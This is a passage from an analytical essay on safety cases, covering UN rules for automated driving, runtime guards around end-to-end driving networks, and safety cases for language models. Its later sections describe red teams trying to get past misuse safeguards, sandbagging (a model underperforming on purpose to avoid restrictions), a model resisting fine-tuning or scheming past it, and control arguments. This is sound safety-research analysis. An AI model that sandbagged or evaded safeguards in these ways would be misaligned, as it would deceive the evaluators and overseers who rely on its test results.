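An annex lists behaviour by other road users that the system may encounter. It describes animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists, which would help a team using the Warwick worksheets notice the horse they might otherwise overlook. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

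Three further duties support the safety case:

- *Safety management.* The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the product.
- *Testing.* It has to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that each test environment is credible. In the draft, the rules for simulation sometimes extend to the qualifications of individual staff.
- *Reporting.* It has to notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards and describe wider trends at regular intervals. The car also needs a recorder for safety data.

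The audit can have the same problem as the published parts of Wayve's case, because an auditor may confirm that a document exists without learning whether the process works. One proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make this more likely. It would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of communication channels. It would also drop the expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence, and would have auditors look for training plans instead.

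Reporting is more useful for a single learned model, because it concerns results. The European Commission has been studying which early warning signs manufacturers could monitor. It used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and measured how well simple indicators separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the distance measure would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Neither measure requires knowledge of the software. But a network may crash in ways that human drivers rarely do, such as swerving on an empty road, and following distance would give no warning of that.

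### Which careful driver?

The proposed guidance describes the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator, and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. The manufacturer may compare the car with a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour more directly, or do both. The guidance does not presume that any one approach is better.

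The choice of benchmark can decide whether a fleet counts as safer than a human driver. If average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and careful drivers have 50, a fleet with 60 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Of Waymo's two benchmarks, only the alert driver in its collision avoidance tests is close to the wording of the UN rules.

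A manufacturer might assess behaviour by listing situations and checking whether the car does what a careful driver would do in each. This resembles Yu and colleagues' method for SimLingo, and the manufacturer would likewise have to show that its list is complete.

The guidance is not meant to create new duties, so it can't settle which benchmark is right. Two manufacturers could therefore submit safety cases that use quite different benchmarks, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept both.

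### Whether one network could comply

A manufacturer could probably comply using a single learned network, without a component argument for the driving itself. The draft GTR describes itself as performance-based and technology-neutral. Stronger evidence comes from a paper that Japan presented to the UN working group in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The paper describes end-to-end systems as a single AI model that performs the whole driving task. It proposes that the group identify the issues these systems raise, discuss whether they need specific requirements, and then amend the rules. The group would hardly need to start with those questions if the rules already excluded such systems or had special requirements for them.

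A car driven by a single learned model would still have brakes, steering and sensors. The manufacturer would need to show what happens when one of these fails, and could do so with conventional safety arguments about components.

Japan's paper also lists three concerns about end-to-end systems, each of which could make it harder to convince an authority. The first is that people can see little of how the network reaches a decision. The second is that test results may be hard to reproduce. If the authority repeats a test and the car brakes later than it did for the manufacturer, neither side may know which result is typical. The third is that the root cause of an accident may be hard to find. If the system is a single network, engineers could report what the car did and retrain the network, but they would struggle to show that they had fixed the cause.

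Delegates had raised related subjects before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists 2025 papers from Canada on verifying the traceability of safety claims, from the European Commission on data recording for end-to-end systems, and from industry groups on a statement about artificial intelligence. Traceability could mean tracing a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians in rain", to the tests that support it. A manufacturer with one network could meet a rule that required this. Traceability could also mean tracing the claim to a part of the network responsible for pedestrians. The manufacturer can't do that, so a rule that required it would exclude single learned models.

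According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN document on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn while in use. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled software update. This prevents a network from changing unnoticed, but it doesn't settle how much of the evidence for the old version still applies to the new one. The working group lists system updates and their thresholds among its future topics, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

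A separate UN group is still drafting a reference document on managing AI risks in vehicles. Its outline, according to GlobalAutoRegs, treats data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact" and calls for several sources of evidence. This approach could give datasets the separate branch of the safety case that the Warwick worksheets lack.

The rules therefore leave a good deal to judgement:

| Subject | What the rules require | What remains to be judged |
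|---|---|---|
| Standard of driving | At least the safety of a competent and careful driver, and no unreasonable risk | Who that driver is and how to make the comparison |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | How to divide the argument, and whether it is convincing |
| Tests | Credible simulation, track and road tests | How much testing is enough |
| Safety management | An audited system for the whole life cycle | Whether the system works in practice |
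| Official checks | A review of the safety case, with the option of confirmatory tests | Which results to check, and how often to repeat a test |

### When a driver supervises

No. 185 does not apply to systems that a driver has to supervise. Tesla's supervised system relies heavily on end-to-end learning and can do much of the driving, but it counts as driver assistance because a driver has to supervise it. The UN has a separate regulation, No. 171, for assistance systems that steer and control speed continuously. Under No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible" and have to monitor the road and the system permanently.

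This changes the claim that the safety case has to support. If the network makes dangerous errors at a rate e and the driver fails to correct a share m of them, the rate of uncorrected errors is

e × m

Suppose the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and the driver misses 1 in 100 of these errors. One error in 100,000 hours then goes uncorrected. If an update reduces dangerous errors to one in 10,000 hours, but drivers become so used to the system that they miss 1 in 10, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence about drivers as well as the network, including whether the car can detect when drivers stop paying attention.

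In the safety case, the driver is a second component. The manufacturer can state what the driver has to do, measure how well drivers do it and argue that they contain some of the network's faults. This partly makes up for a single learned model's lack of separate components. But the driver is a poor backup, because low sun can blind both the camera and the driver, and some errors leave no time to react.

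For the same reason, a good record under supervision is weak evidence for a car that drives alone. In a million hours, the first network above would make 1,000 dangerous errors, and drivers would miss 10 of them. Counting only those 10 would underestimate the danger of removing the driver by a factor of 100. To estimate that danger, developers would have to examine every intervention and work out what the car would have done without it. An approval for Tesla's system as driver assistance would therefore not show that its network could meet No. 185.

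*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns against underestimating how much these systems demand of the people who supervise them. Drivers may mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention.

A Level 3 car has a related problem when it hands control back to the driver. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed stricter rules for this handover. Before the system gives up control, the driver would have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The car would switch off any film it was showing as soon as the handover began, and could take control again if the driver was not driving safely.

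### Rules without a pass mark

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces the session report. The international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers welcomed the approach because it leaves room for innovation. A rule that required separate tests of perception and planning would bar a single learned model even if it drove better than its competitors. Fixed tests are also weaker for any learned system because a developer can train it on the test scenes.

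Consumer advocates and carmakers both object to the lack of criteria. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, and that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States. It wants independent experts or the regulator to check them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, says that nobody has defined the human benchmark or how much validation is sufficient. But it doubts that outside reviewers would make the judgement less subjective, and prefers measurable criteria based on driving scenarios.

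Some measurable criteria would be hard to apply to a single learned model. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver does, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Testers could run that test on a separate perception module, but with a single network they might have to infer what it had detected from how the car moved.

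Other requirements are precise but impossible to demonstrate, such as the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". By the 3/p rule, collision-free driving can support a claim that collisions are rare, but no amount of it can show that the rate is zero. The Alliance wants to replace the requirement with a test of unreasonable risk, because a manufacturer could at least provide evidence that its system passes.

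Regulators could set more pass marks without prescribing an architecture. They might specify a maximum rate of serious crashes, the confidence the evidence must provide, and the share of mileage from before retraining that still counts afterward. An assessor could apply all three to a single network. For the rarest failures, however, a manufacturer could not drive far enough before launch to show that it meets a strict limit, so the assessor would again have to judge an argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the safety-case provisions are on the agenda for the working group's next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

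## Guards around a learned model

A supervising driver can guard a learned model, but a driver's attention can drift. An automated guard avoids this problem. It checks the path or answer the model proposes and, if necessary, changes it, blocks it or hands control to a simpler fallback.

Engineers can write requirements for a guard and test it by itself, even if nobody understands what happens inside the model. This restores one of the boundaries that a single network lacks. How much the guard helps depends mostly on whether it fails at the same moments as the model.

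### The failures they share

Suppose the model proposes hazardous actions at a rate r. A share b of these arise in conditions that defeat the model and the guard together, such as fog that hides a pedestrian from both. The guard misses a fraction m of the rest. Hazardous actions then get through at a rate of

r(b + (1 − b)m)

If a model proposes one hazardous action in 10,000 hours (r = 0.0001 per hour), with m = 1% and b = 5%, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so about 6% of the hazardous actions get through. Shared failures account for 84% of these.

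| Guard | One hazardous action gets through in |
|---|---|
| m = 1%, b = 5% | 168,000 hours |
| Own misses halved (m = 0.5%) | 183,000 hours |
| Shared failures halved (b = 2.5%) | 288,000 hours |
| No shared failures (b = 0) | 1,000,000 hours |

An engineer who spends a year perfecting the guard's rules may therefore gain less than one who gives the guard its own sensor.

b is also the hardest of the three numbers to measure. Testers can estimate m by giving the guard made-up dangerous plans. By the 3/p rule, catching 300 of these without a miss supports a miss rate below 1%. But made-up plans don't come from the conditions that fooled the model, so testers learn little about b from them. To estimate b, they need the model's real failures. If the guard caught about 50 of those without a miss, that would support the combined figure of 6%, but at one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting 50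 would take 500,000 hours.

Testing the guarded car as a whole would take just as long. A guard reduces the testing needed only if the engineers can provoke genuine failures faster in simulation, or can argue from the design that the model and guard share few failures. BMW's engineers make this kind of design argument for their three sensor channels.

### Argus

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for end-to-end driving networks. The guard has a monitor, a fallback driver, and a gate that selects whether the network or the fallback driver controls the vehicle.

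The monitor uses the car's cameras to build a bird's-eye map of the surroundings. It projects the network's planned path and the movement of other road users three seconds ahead, then checks for overlaps. Because predictions are less accurate further ahead, it gradually enlarges the box around each vehicle, up to double the original size for other cars. It flags a collision only if the predicted moment of impact is not moving later from one check to the next, so that it doesn't interrupt a network that is already avoiding the danger. It also flags when the car is about to run a stop sign or red light, or has stopped for no good reason.

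In the researchers' chosen settings, the gate takes control when four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, and returns it after 20 clean checks in a row. Until then, the fallback driver plots a smooth curve to the next navigation point and searches for a way around any fixed obstacle. It sets the speed with a standard car-following formula that slows the car as the gap ahead closes. If several vehicles, pedestrians or stop lines are in the way, it calculates a speed for each and drives at the lowest.

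Wang and her co-workers tested Argus in the CARLA simulator on three end-to-end networks. Each network drove by itself, then with Argus, and then with a version of Argus that received perfect information about the scene from the simulator. These are the results on Bench2Drive's 220 short routes:

| | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation, network alone | 14.6% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
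| With Argus | 32.7% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| With Argus and perfect scene data | 38.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% |
| Collisions per km, network alone | 8.23 | 10.66 | 10.67 |
| With Argus | 4.31 | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| With Argus and perfect scene data | 4.19 | 3.90 | 4.14 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions. The paper's headline figure, a 150% improvement in driving score, is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on 20 long ones, where the scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100 and no car completed a route cleanly. Argus also did better than REDriver, an earlier safety layer, when the researchers fitted each to Apollo, a driving system with conventional modules. Apollo succeeded on 12.7% of the short routes by itself, 30.5% with REDriver and 36.8% with Argus.

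All three networks drove poorly, with eight or more collisions per kilometre. A network good enough for public roads would make fewer mistakes, and those that remained might be harder for a guard to catch.

A guard can also notice danger far more often than it prevents harm. Argus took over before 94% of violations, but collisions on the short routes fell by only 51%. With perfect scene data, the figures were 97% and 57%. An assessor who saw only the 94% would therefore expect a much safer car. The fraction m in the formula has to cover the whole guard, because a takeover that comes too late is as bad as none.

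Computing time could make this worse on a real road. In the simulator, the checks were 0.05 seconds apart, but each took about 0.37 seconds to compute on the researchers' machines. At that pace, four flags would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Wang and her co-workers consider the monitor fast enough because UniAD takes longer to produce a plan.

The proof that the guarded car stays safe assumes accurate perception, which is the assumption most likely to fail in the cases that matter. The speed formula also uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road, so the proof would need realistic numbers before it could support a claim about a real car.

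### Five rules for a finished driver

A guard can also leave control to the network and correct only its final commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a guard to TFv6, a strong end-to-end network, without retraining it. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed.

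Most of the rules come down to whether the car can still stop. If it has a distance d in which to stop and can brake at a rate a, its speed must not exceed

v = √(2ad)

Each of the guard's rules limits either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard replaces a command that breaks a limit with the nearest one that doesn't. For example, if a car has 15 metres left before a red light, after subtracting a safety margin, and can brake at 5 m/s², its maximum speed is 12.2 m/s, or 44 km/h. The guard would therefore make a car doing 50 km/h brake, but not one doing 40 km/h. An investigator can trace any intervention to the rule that caused it.

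The rules are simple enough to check by hand, but most of their input comes from the network they are supposed to check. The guard reads TFv6's list of detected objects, its map of the scene and its planned path. If TFv6 fails to detect a red light, the red-light rule probably won't trigger. That failure is part of b in the formula, and improving the rule would not prevent it.

The obstacle rule is less exposed because it also uses radar returns, which can reveal a solid object that the network doesn't recognise. In one test, TFv6 mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard braked.

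The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive's pairs of familiar and altered routes:

| | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on altered routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Runs with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs with driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |

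Pedestrian collisions fell by about half, from about 19 to 9 in 300 runs, though these counts are small. The guard made results slightly worse on familiar routes, where TFv6 rarely fails without it. On Bench2Drive, for example, success fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The guard also can't find a better path, so when TFv6 planned to drive in the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car.

A more capable fallback could steer around the danger, but it may cause other crashes. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) pairs an older network, TransFuser++, with a planner that searches for the path of least risk. A checker hands control to the planner when the risk along the network's path exceeds a threshold. In 160 simulated runs in which another vehicle ran a red light, collisions with vehicles fell from 48 to 5. But the car also hit trees or fences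 7 times, which never happened with the network alone. At one junction, the planner had planned a swerve away from the other vehicle that was sharper than the car could make.

TFv6, with no guard, had 8 collisions in the same runs. Replacing the driving model therefore worked about as well as guarding it. The comparison may overstate how well the guard works, because the guard received some perfect information from the simulator, including other vehicles' speeds and which of them were ambulances, and ran slower than real time.

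Even an emergency stop needs its own safety argument. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a system that checks a learned plan and a rule-based plan and makes an emergency stop if neither passes. The stop doesn't have to pass the checks. That is reasonable as a last resort, but a safety case would still have to consider what happens when a car stops abruptly in the fast lane of a motorway.

Engineers can reduce shared failures by giving the guard separate sensors, as the radar channel partly does, or its own perception system. According to NVIDIA, its commercial DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end stack, which runs the Alpamayo model, with a safety-certified perception and planning stack. An argument that the two stacks fail independently would still have to cover anything they share, such as a camera that could get dirty.

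*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes another kind of monitor, which checks whether a network's planned path matches its written reasoning. It could catch a network that writes that it will turn left but plans a right turn. But if the network fails to detect a cyclist, it may write a sensible explanation for an empty road and plan a path that matches, and the monitor would not catch the error.

### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

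Developers of language models also use guards, mainly to stop people from getting help with serious crimes. A developer may not need them if the model is too weak to provide that help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for a safety case based on safeguards once the model is capable enough to provide it.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. They assume that the model could give meaningful help to novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The case has one top claim and three supporting claims:

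| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold T | The three claims below |
| It could do so only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of what the model can do |
| With the safeguards in place and the developer's policies followed, risk through that route stays below T | Tests of the safeguards, a model of added risk and a plan for responding to change |
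| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them |

The hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, verifies users' identities and bans repeat offenders. Separate classifiers check each request and each answer. The developer pays people who report weaknesses, and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours. The classifiers are guards in the strict sense, but the refusals add no separate boundary because they come from the same network that would otherwise answer the request.

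To test the safeguards, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A hired red team then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer doesn't ban members during the test, because bans would interrupt their work. Instead, it adds the delay each ban would have caused, which it estimates in a separate test. The result is a curve that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.

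The curve is useful only if the red team is at least as good as the people it stands in for. The developer therefore hires skilled testers, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It does not train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, apart from routine updates that any user's attempt could trigger, so that they don't become good only at stopping the red team.

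*From time to risk.* The developer then estimates how much harm to expect in a year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given p(t). If someone would have had a certain chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 60 days, that person now needs 90 days to reach the same chance. The assistant's added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

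Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people try each year, and that anyone who lasts 30 days with the unprotected assistant has a 10% chance of success. If 20% of them would last that long, the developer should expect one success a year (ignoring shorter attempts). If the safeguards raise the time needed to 90 days, and only 2% would last that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If 0.04 successes a year would have happened without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.06. The developer multiplies this 0.06 by D and compares the result with T.

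This calculation connects the tests to the top claim, which is what Salay and colleagues found missing from an earlier template for autonomous vehicles. It also relies on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- A fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
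- Safeguards don't change which requests people make, or in what order.
- People aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Independence looks like the hardest to make conservative because the danger, as with a car and its guard, comes from failures that happen together. If one person publishes a way past the safeguards, everyone else's attempts become easier the same day.

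The developer does not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above T. After release, the red team keeps working and looks for methods that other people have found. If the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To find out whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to do the rest of the work. The simulation assumes that news of the failure doesn't attract more people or make them start sooner, either of which would shorten the three months. The plan fails for harms that take only days, which they leave for future work.

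Much of the case depends on expert judgement, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's numbers are cautious. The paper describes this model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The case also leaves out skilled and well-funded groups, so a developer worried about them would need another argument. Anyone who stole a copy of the learned model could run it without the classifiers, which would defeat the last claim in the table.

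Researchers have sketched similar safety cases for guarding against a model that may itself be uncooperative.

### Clearance and meaning

A driving guard can check a physical condition, such as whether the car can stop in the remaining distance. Engineers can test this rule by measuring stopping distances on a track. Most of the uncertainty is in the guard's inputs. When Argus received perfect scene data, cars using Argus obeyed every stop sign and red light.

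A text guard has to judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, which it can't measure directly because it depends on what the reader already knows and intends. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a drug. More accurate inputs wouldn't help, because the guard already has every word of the conversation. The judgement usually has to come from another learned model, whose safety is hard to establish for the same reasons as the first one's.

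However, a text guard has a much easier fallback, because it can withhold the answer. A driving guard must find a safe way to end a manoeuvre at 100 km/h, which can go wrong, as the trees and fences in Janssen's tests show.

Weather, sensors and training data determine the share b for a car, so it should stay fairly stable until one of them changes. But for a language model under deliberate attack, a single discovery can suddenly raise b. Clymer and colleagues measure the time that attackers need and repeat the test after release, so that they don't treat b as a constant.

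### False alarms

A safety case also has to limit a guard's needless interventions. The researchers who tested Argus counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation, and by that definition about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. They also tried other settings with UniAD on ten routes. When a single flag triggered a takeover, the guard missed no violations, but 70% of its takeovers were unnecessary. When it needed eight flags out of ten, it missed half the violations.

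Needless braking can itself cause a crash. If the guard intervenes needlessly at a rate f, and a fraction h of those interventions cause harm, the total becomes

r(b + (1 − b)m) + fh

In the earlier example, the guard let through about 6 hazardous actions per million hours. If it also brakes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and 1 in 100 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, it adds 10 collisions per million hours, more than the number of hazardous actions it lets through.

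The acceptable rate of false alarms is therefore low. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one needless emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, a developer would need 30,000 hours without such an event to support that limit. This test is fairly easy to run, because engineers can replay recordings of ordinary driving and count how often the guard would have braked.

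For language models, most false alarms arise because so many users are innocent. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a guard catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 99 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. A refused answer is usually a nuisance, but a ban or a report to the police is serious. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore suspends an account first, then warns the user, and then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases before anyone contacts the authorities.

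Guan and colleagues want researchers to report what triggers a guard, how often it intervenes and how this affects progress and comfort. Such records would also give a developer useful evidence when the model changes. The tests of the guard's own rules should remain valid after retraining, since the rules haven't changed. But the new network may make mistakes where the old one didn't, and the guard may be unable to detect some of them, so b has to be estimated again.

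## The argument that a language model cannot do the harm

A developer that leaves out safeguards because its language model is too weak to help with a serious crime has to show that this is true. In an inability argument, the developer concludes from tests the model failed that it could not cause a given harm, even if someone tried to make it do so.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, place inability first among four families of argument, and illustrate each with a reason why a robber won't steal a diamond. (Joshua Clymer also led the later work on safeguards against misuse.)

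| Family | Claim | The robber and the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It cannot do so given the measures around it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | The robber doesn't steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond |

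Safeguards around a language model are part of a control argument. Waymo's crash record is closer to a trustworthiness argument, because any working car is able to crash, and the record shows that Waymo's cars seldom do.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but give them the lowest mark for scalability. A system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also do some of what testers worry about, such as earning enough money to keep copies of itself running on the internet.

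### One branch of the cyber template

The simplest inability argument is a list of red lines, each a dangerous capability, with evidence that the model has crossed none of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a sketch of this kind. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a much fuller version for cyberattacks, partly modelled on earlier templates for autonomous vehicles. One branch runs as follows:

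| Level | Claim | What the next step down relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Every attack is either conventional or novel |
| Type of attack | The system would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards | The developer has listed the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm |
| Risk model | A technical non-expert could not use it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | The developer knows which skills this takes |
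| Required capability | It cannot raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | The test tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks |
| Proxy task | It stays below apprentice level on a set of exercises in finding flaws | The test set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use it |
| Test result | It did not beat the apprentice baseline in automated tests with human oversight | Testers drew out the most it can do |
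| Elicitation | Testers tried hard enough, and the system did not underperform on purpose | Nothing else made the score misleadingly low |

A proxy task is a safe stand-in for the real crime. Here the proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a secret string hidden in a computer system. A program can grade these by checking whether the solver found the string.

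To set the pass mark, testers need to know how people score with only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. The system has to stay below 40%, so the argument still holds if the system gives a beginner some help. Goemans and colleagues would prefer to get these baselines from experiments, though volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals.

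This branch divides the attack into steps, which is possible even if the model has no separate parts. One set of exercises covers finding a flaw and another covers exploiting it, much as an engineer might test a car's perception and planning separately. None of the branch's claims concerns a layer or module of the network.

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so dividing it into steps means the safety case has to identify only one that neither the model nor the attacker can manage. A safety case for a car, by contrast, must show that all the critical components work. But attackers can get help elsewhere. If a model can find flaws but can't exploit them, a criminal might buy the exploit. Scoring the steps separately can also miss what the model achieves when it works on both together, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater.

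The tests focus on the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This greatly reduces the amount of testing, but it assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for a model as for a person. A model might search a huge body of code faster than any expert and still fail at something a beginner finds easy.

The template also has no formula like the one in the safeguards case that converted red-team times into expected harm. Goemans and colleagues left numbers out of the top claim because they think nobody can yet reliably check a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold. Experts therefore have to judge how the score on the exercises relates to the risk of a real attack.

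### Getting the most out of the model

A model may score low only because the testers failed to draw out the most it can do. Trying to draw this out is called elicitation. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. They also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the task.

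Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort brings little improvement. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a beginner, but a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers lack. The template sets pass marks low enough to allow for this.

The other concern is sandbagging, in which a model scores badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid restrictions. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is the main check, since a model that has the skill should improve quickly. Clymer and colleagues note that such a model might still not improve, because the examples may be too few or show a method that doesn't suit it, the training may go wrong, or a very advanced model may be able to resist the training.

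One success proves that a model can do something, but if it fails, the testers may just not have found a way to get it to succeed. Failures are even less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If a model tries to exploit a flaw 300 times and always fails, the 3/p rule supports a success rate below 1%. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who also tries 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

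To keep the chance of any success in N attempts below 5%, the success rate p has to be below about 0.05/N. Supporting that rate takes 3/p clean attempts, so testers need

n ≈ 3N/0.05 = 60N

or 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Goemans and colleagues ask for less, because they compare scores with a human baseline. But an average score can hide an exploit that the model finds once in a hundred tries.

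### The claim with no argument beneath it

The other half of the top claim is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack unlike any seen before, so Goemans and colleagues support this half with three documents. One shows that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, one describes how it would revise the safety case, and one describes how it would take the system offline in an emergency.

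Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The objection is one example in a wider University of York critique of how AI researchers have adopted safety cases.

They are right that the diagram leaves out a step, although the accompanying text does explain what each document is for. The omission also makes it harder to notice that the three documents could show that a developer would react to a novel attack, but not that there is no risk of one. This part of the case is therefore an argument about the developer's response rather than an inability argument.

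A year earlier, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had filled in much of the missing argument, with made-up details, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). In their example, the developer detects any novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within the next five, and takes the system offline within one more. They add a side claim that there are no delays between these steps, so the system is offline within seven days. The example also includes the claim that no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

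Because the argument is written out, an assessor can see which parts to doubt. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited flaws for long periods without being noticed, so one day looks like an optimistic estimate. Past losses may also be a poor guide to losses from new attacks that AI makes possible. Barrett and colleagues don't claim the argument is strong, and they point out that it considers only financial harm.

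### How sure is sure enough?

They then tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in the seven-day claim. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. The first multiplies the probabilities that the parts of the argument are true, assuming that they are independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

For illustration, they gave the three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.43, and doubts about the four side claims reduced the result to 0.2. With the second method, the total doubt exceeded 1, so they set the confidence to zero.

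To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, a decision-maker would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven parts. The Warwick framework for self-driving cars has at least 150 subcases, and if its top claim depended on 150 equally doubtful parts, each would need about 99.97% confidence. Nobody could justify such a figure for a claim like "executives will shut down their product within a day".

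Under both methods, confidence also usually falls when an engineer splits a vague claim into five precise ones, even though the argument becomes easier to check. The parts are not really independent, since the same overworked team might be responsible for both monitoring and shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures their methods produce. In an earlier study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only 1 of 19 safety practitioners had a positive view of such calculations.

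Two separate arguments for a claim can also raise confidence in it. As with a car's second sensor channel, the gain depends on the errors in the two arguments being independent.

To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small language model GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The experts gave estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

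The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave a 67% probability to developers having too little incentive to shut a system down, between 62% and 73% to each of six others, and only 19% to a model scheming its way past fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues count it as a benefit that the panel gave similar answers in repeated runs. But 50 instances of the same model are likely to share the same mistakes, so they may agree and still be wrong.

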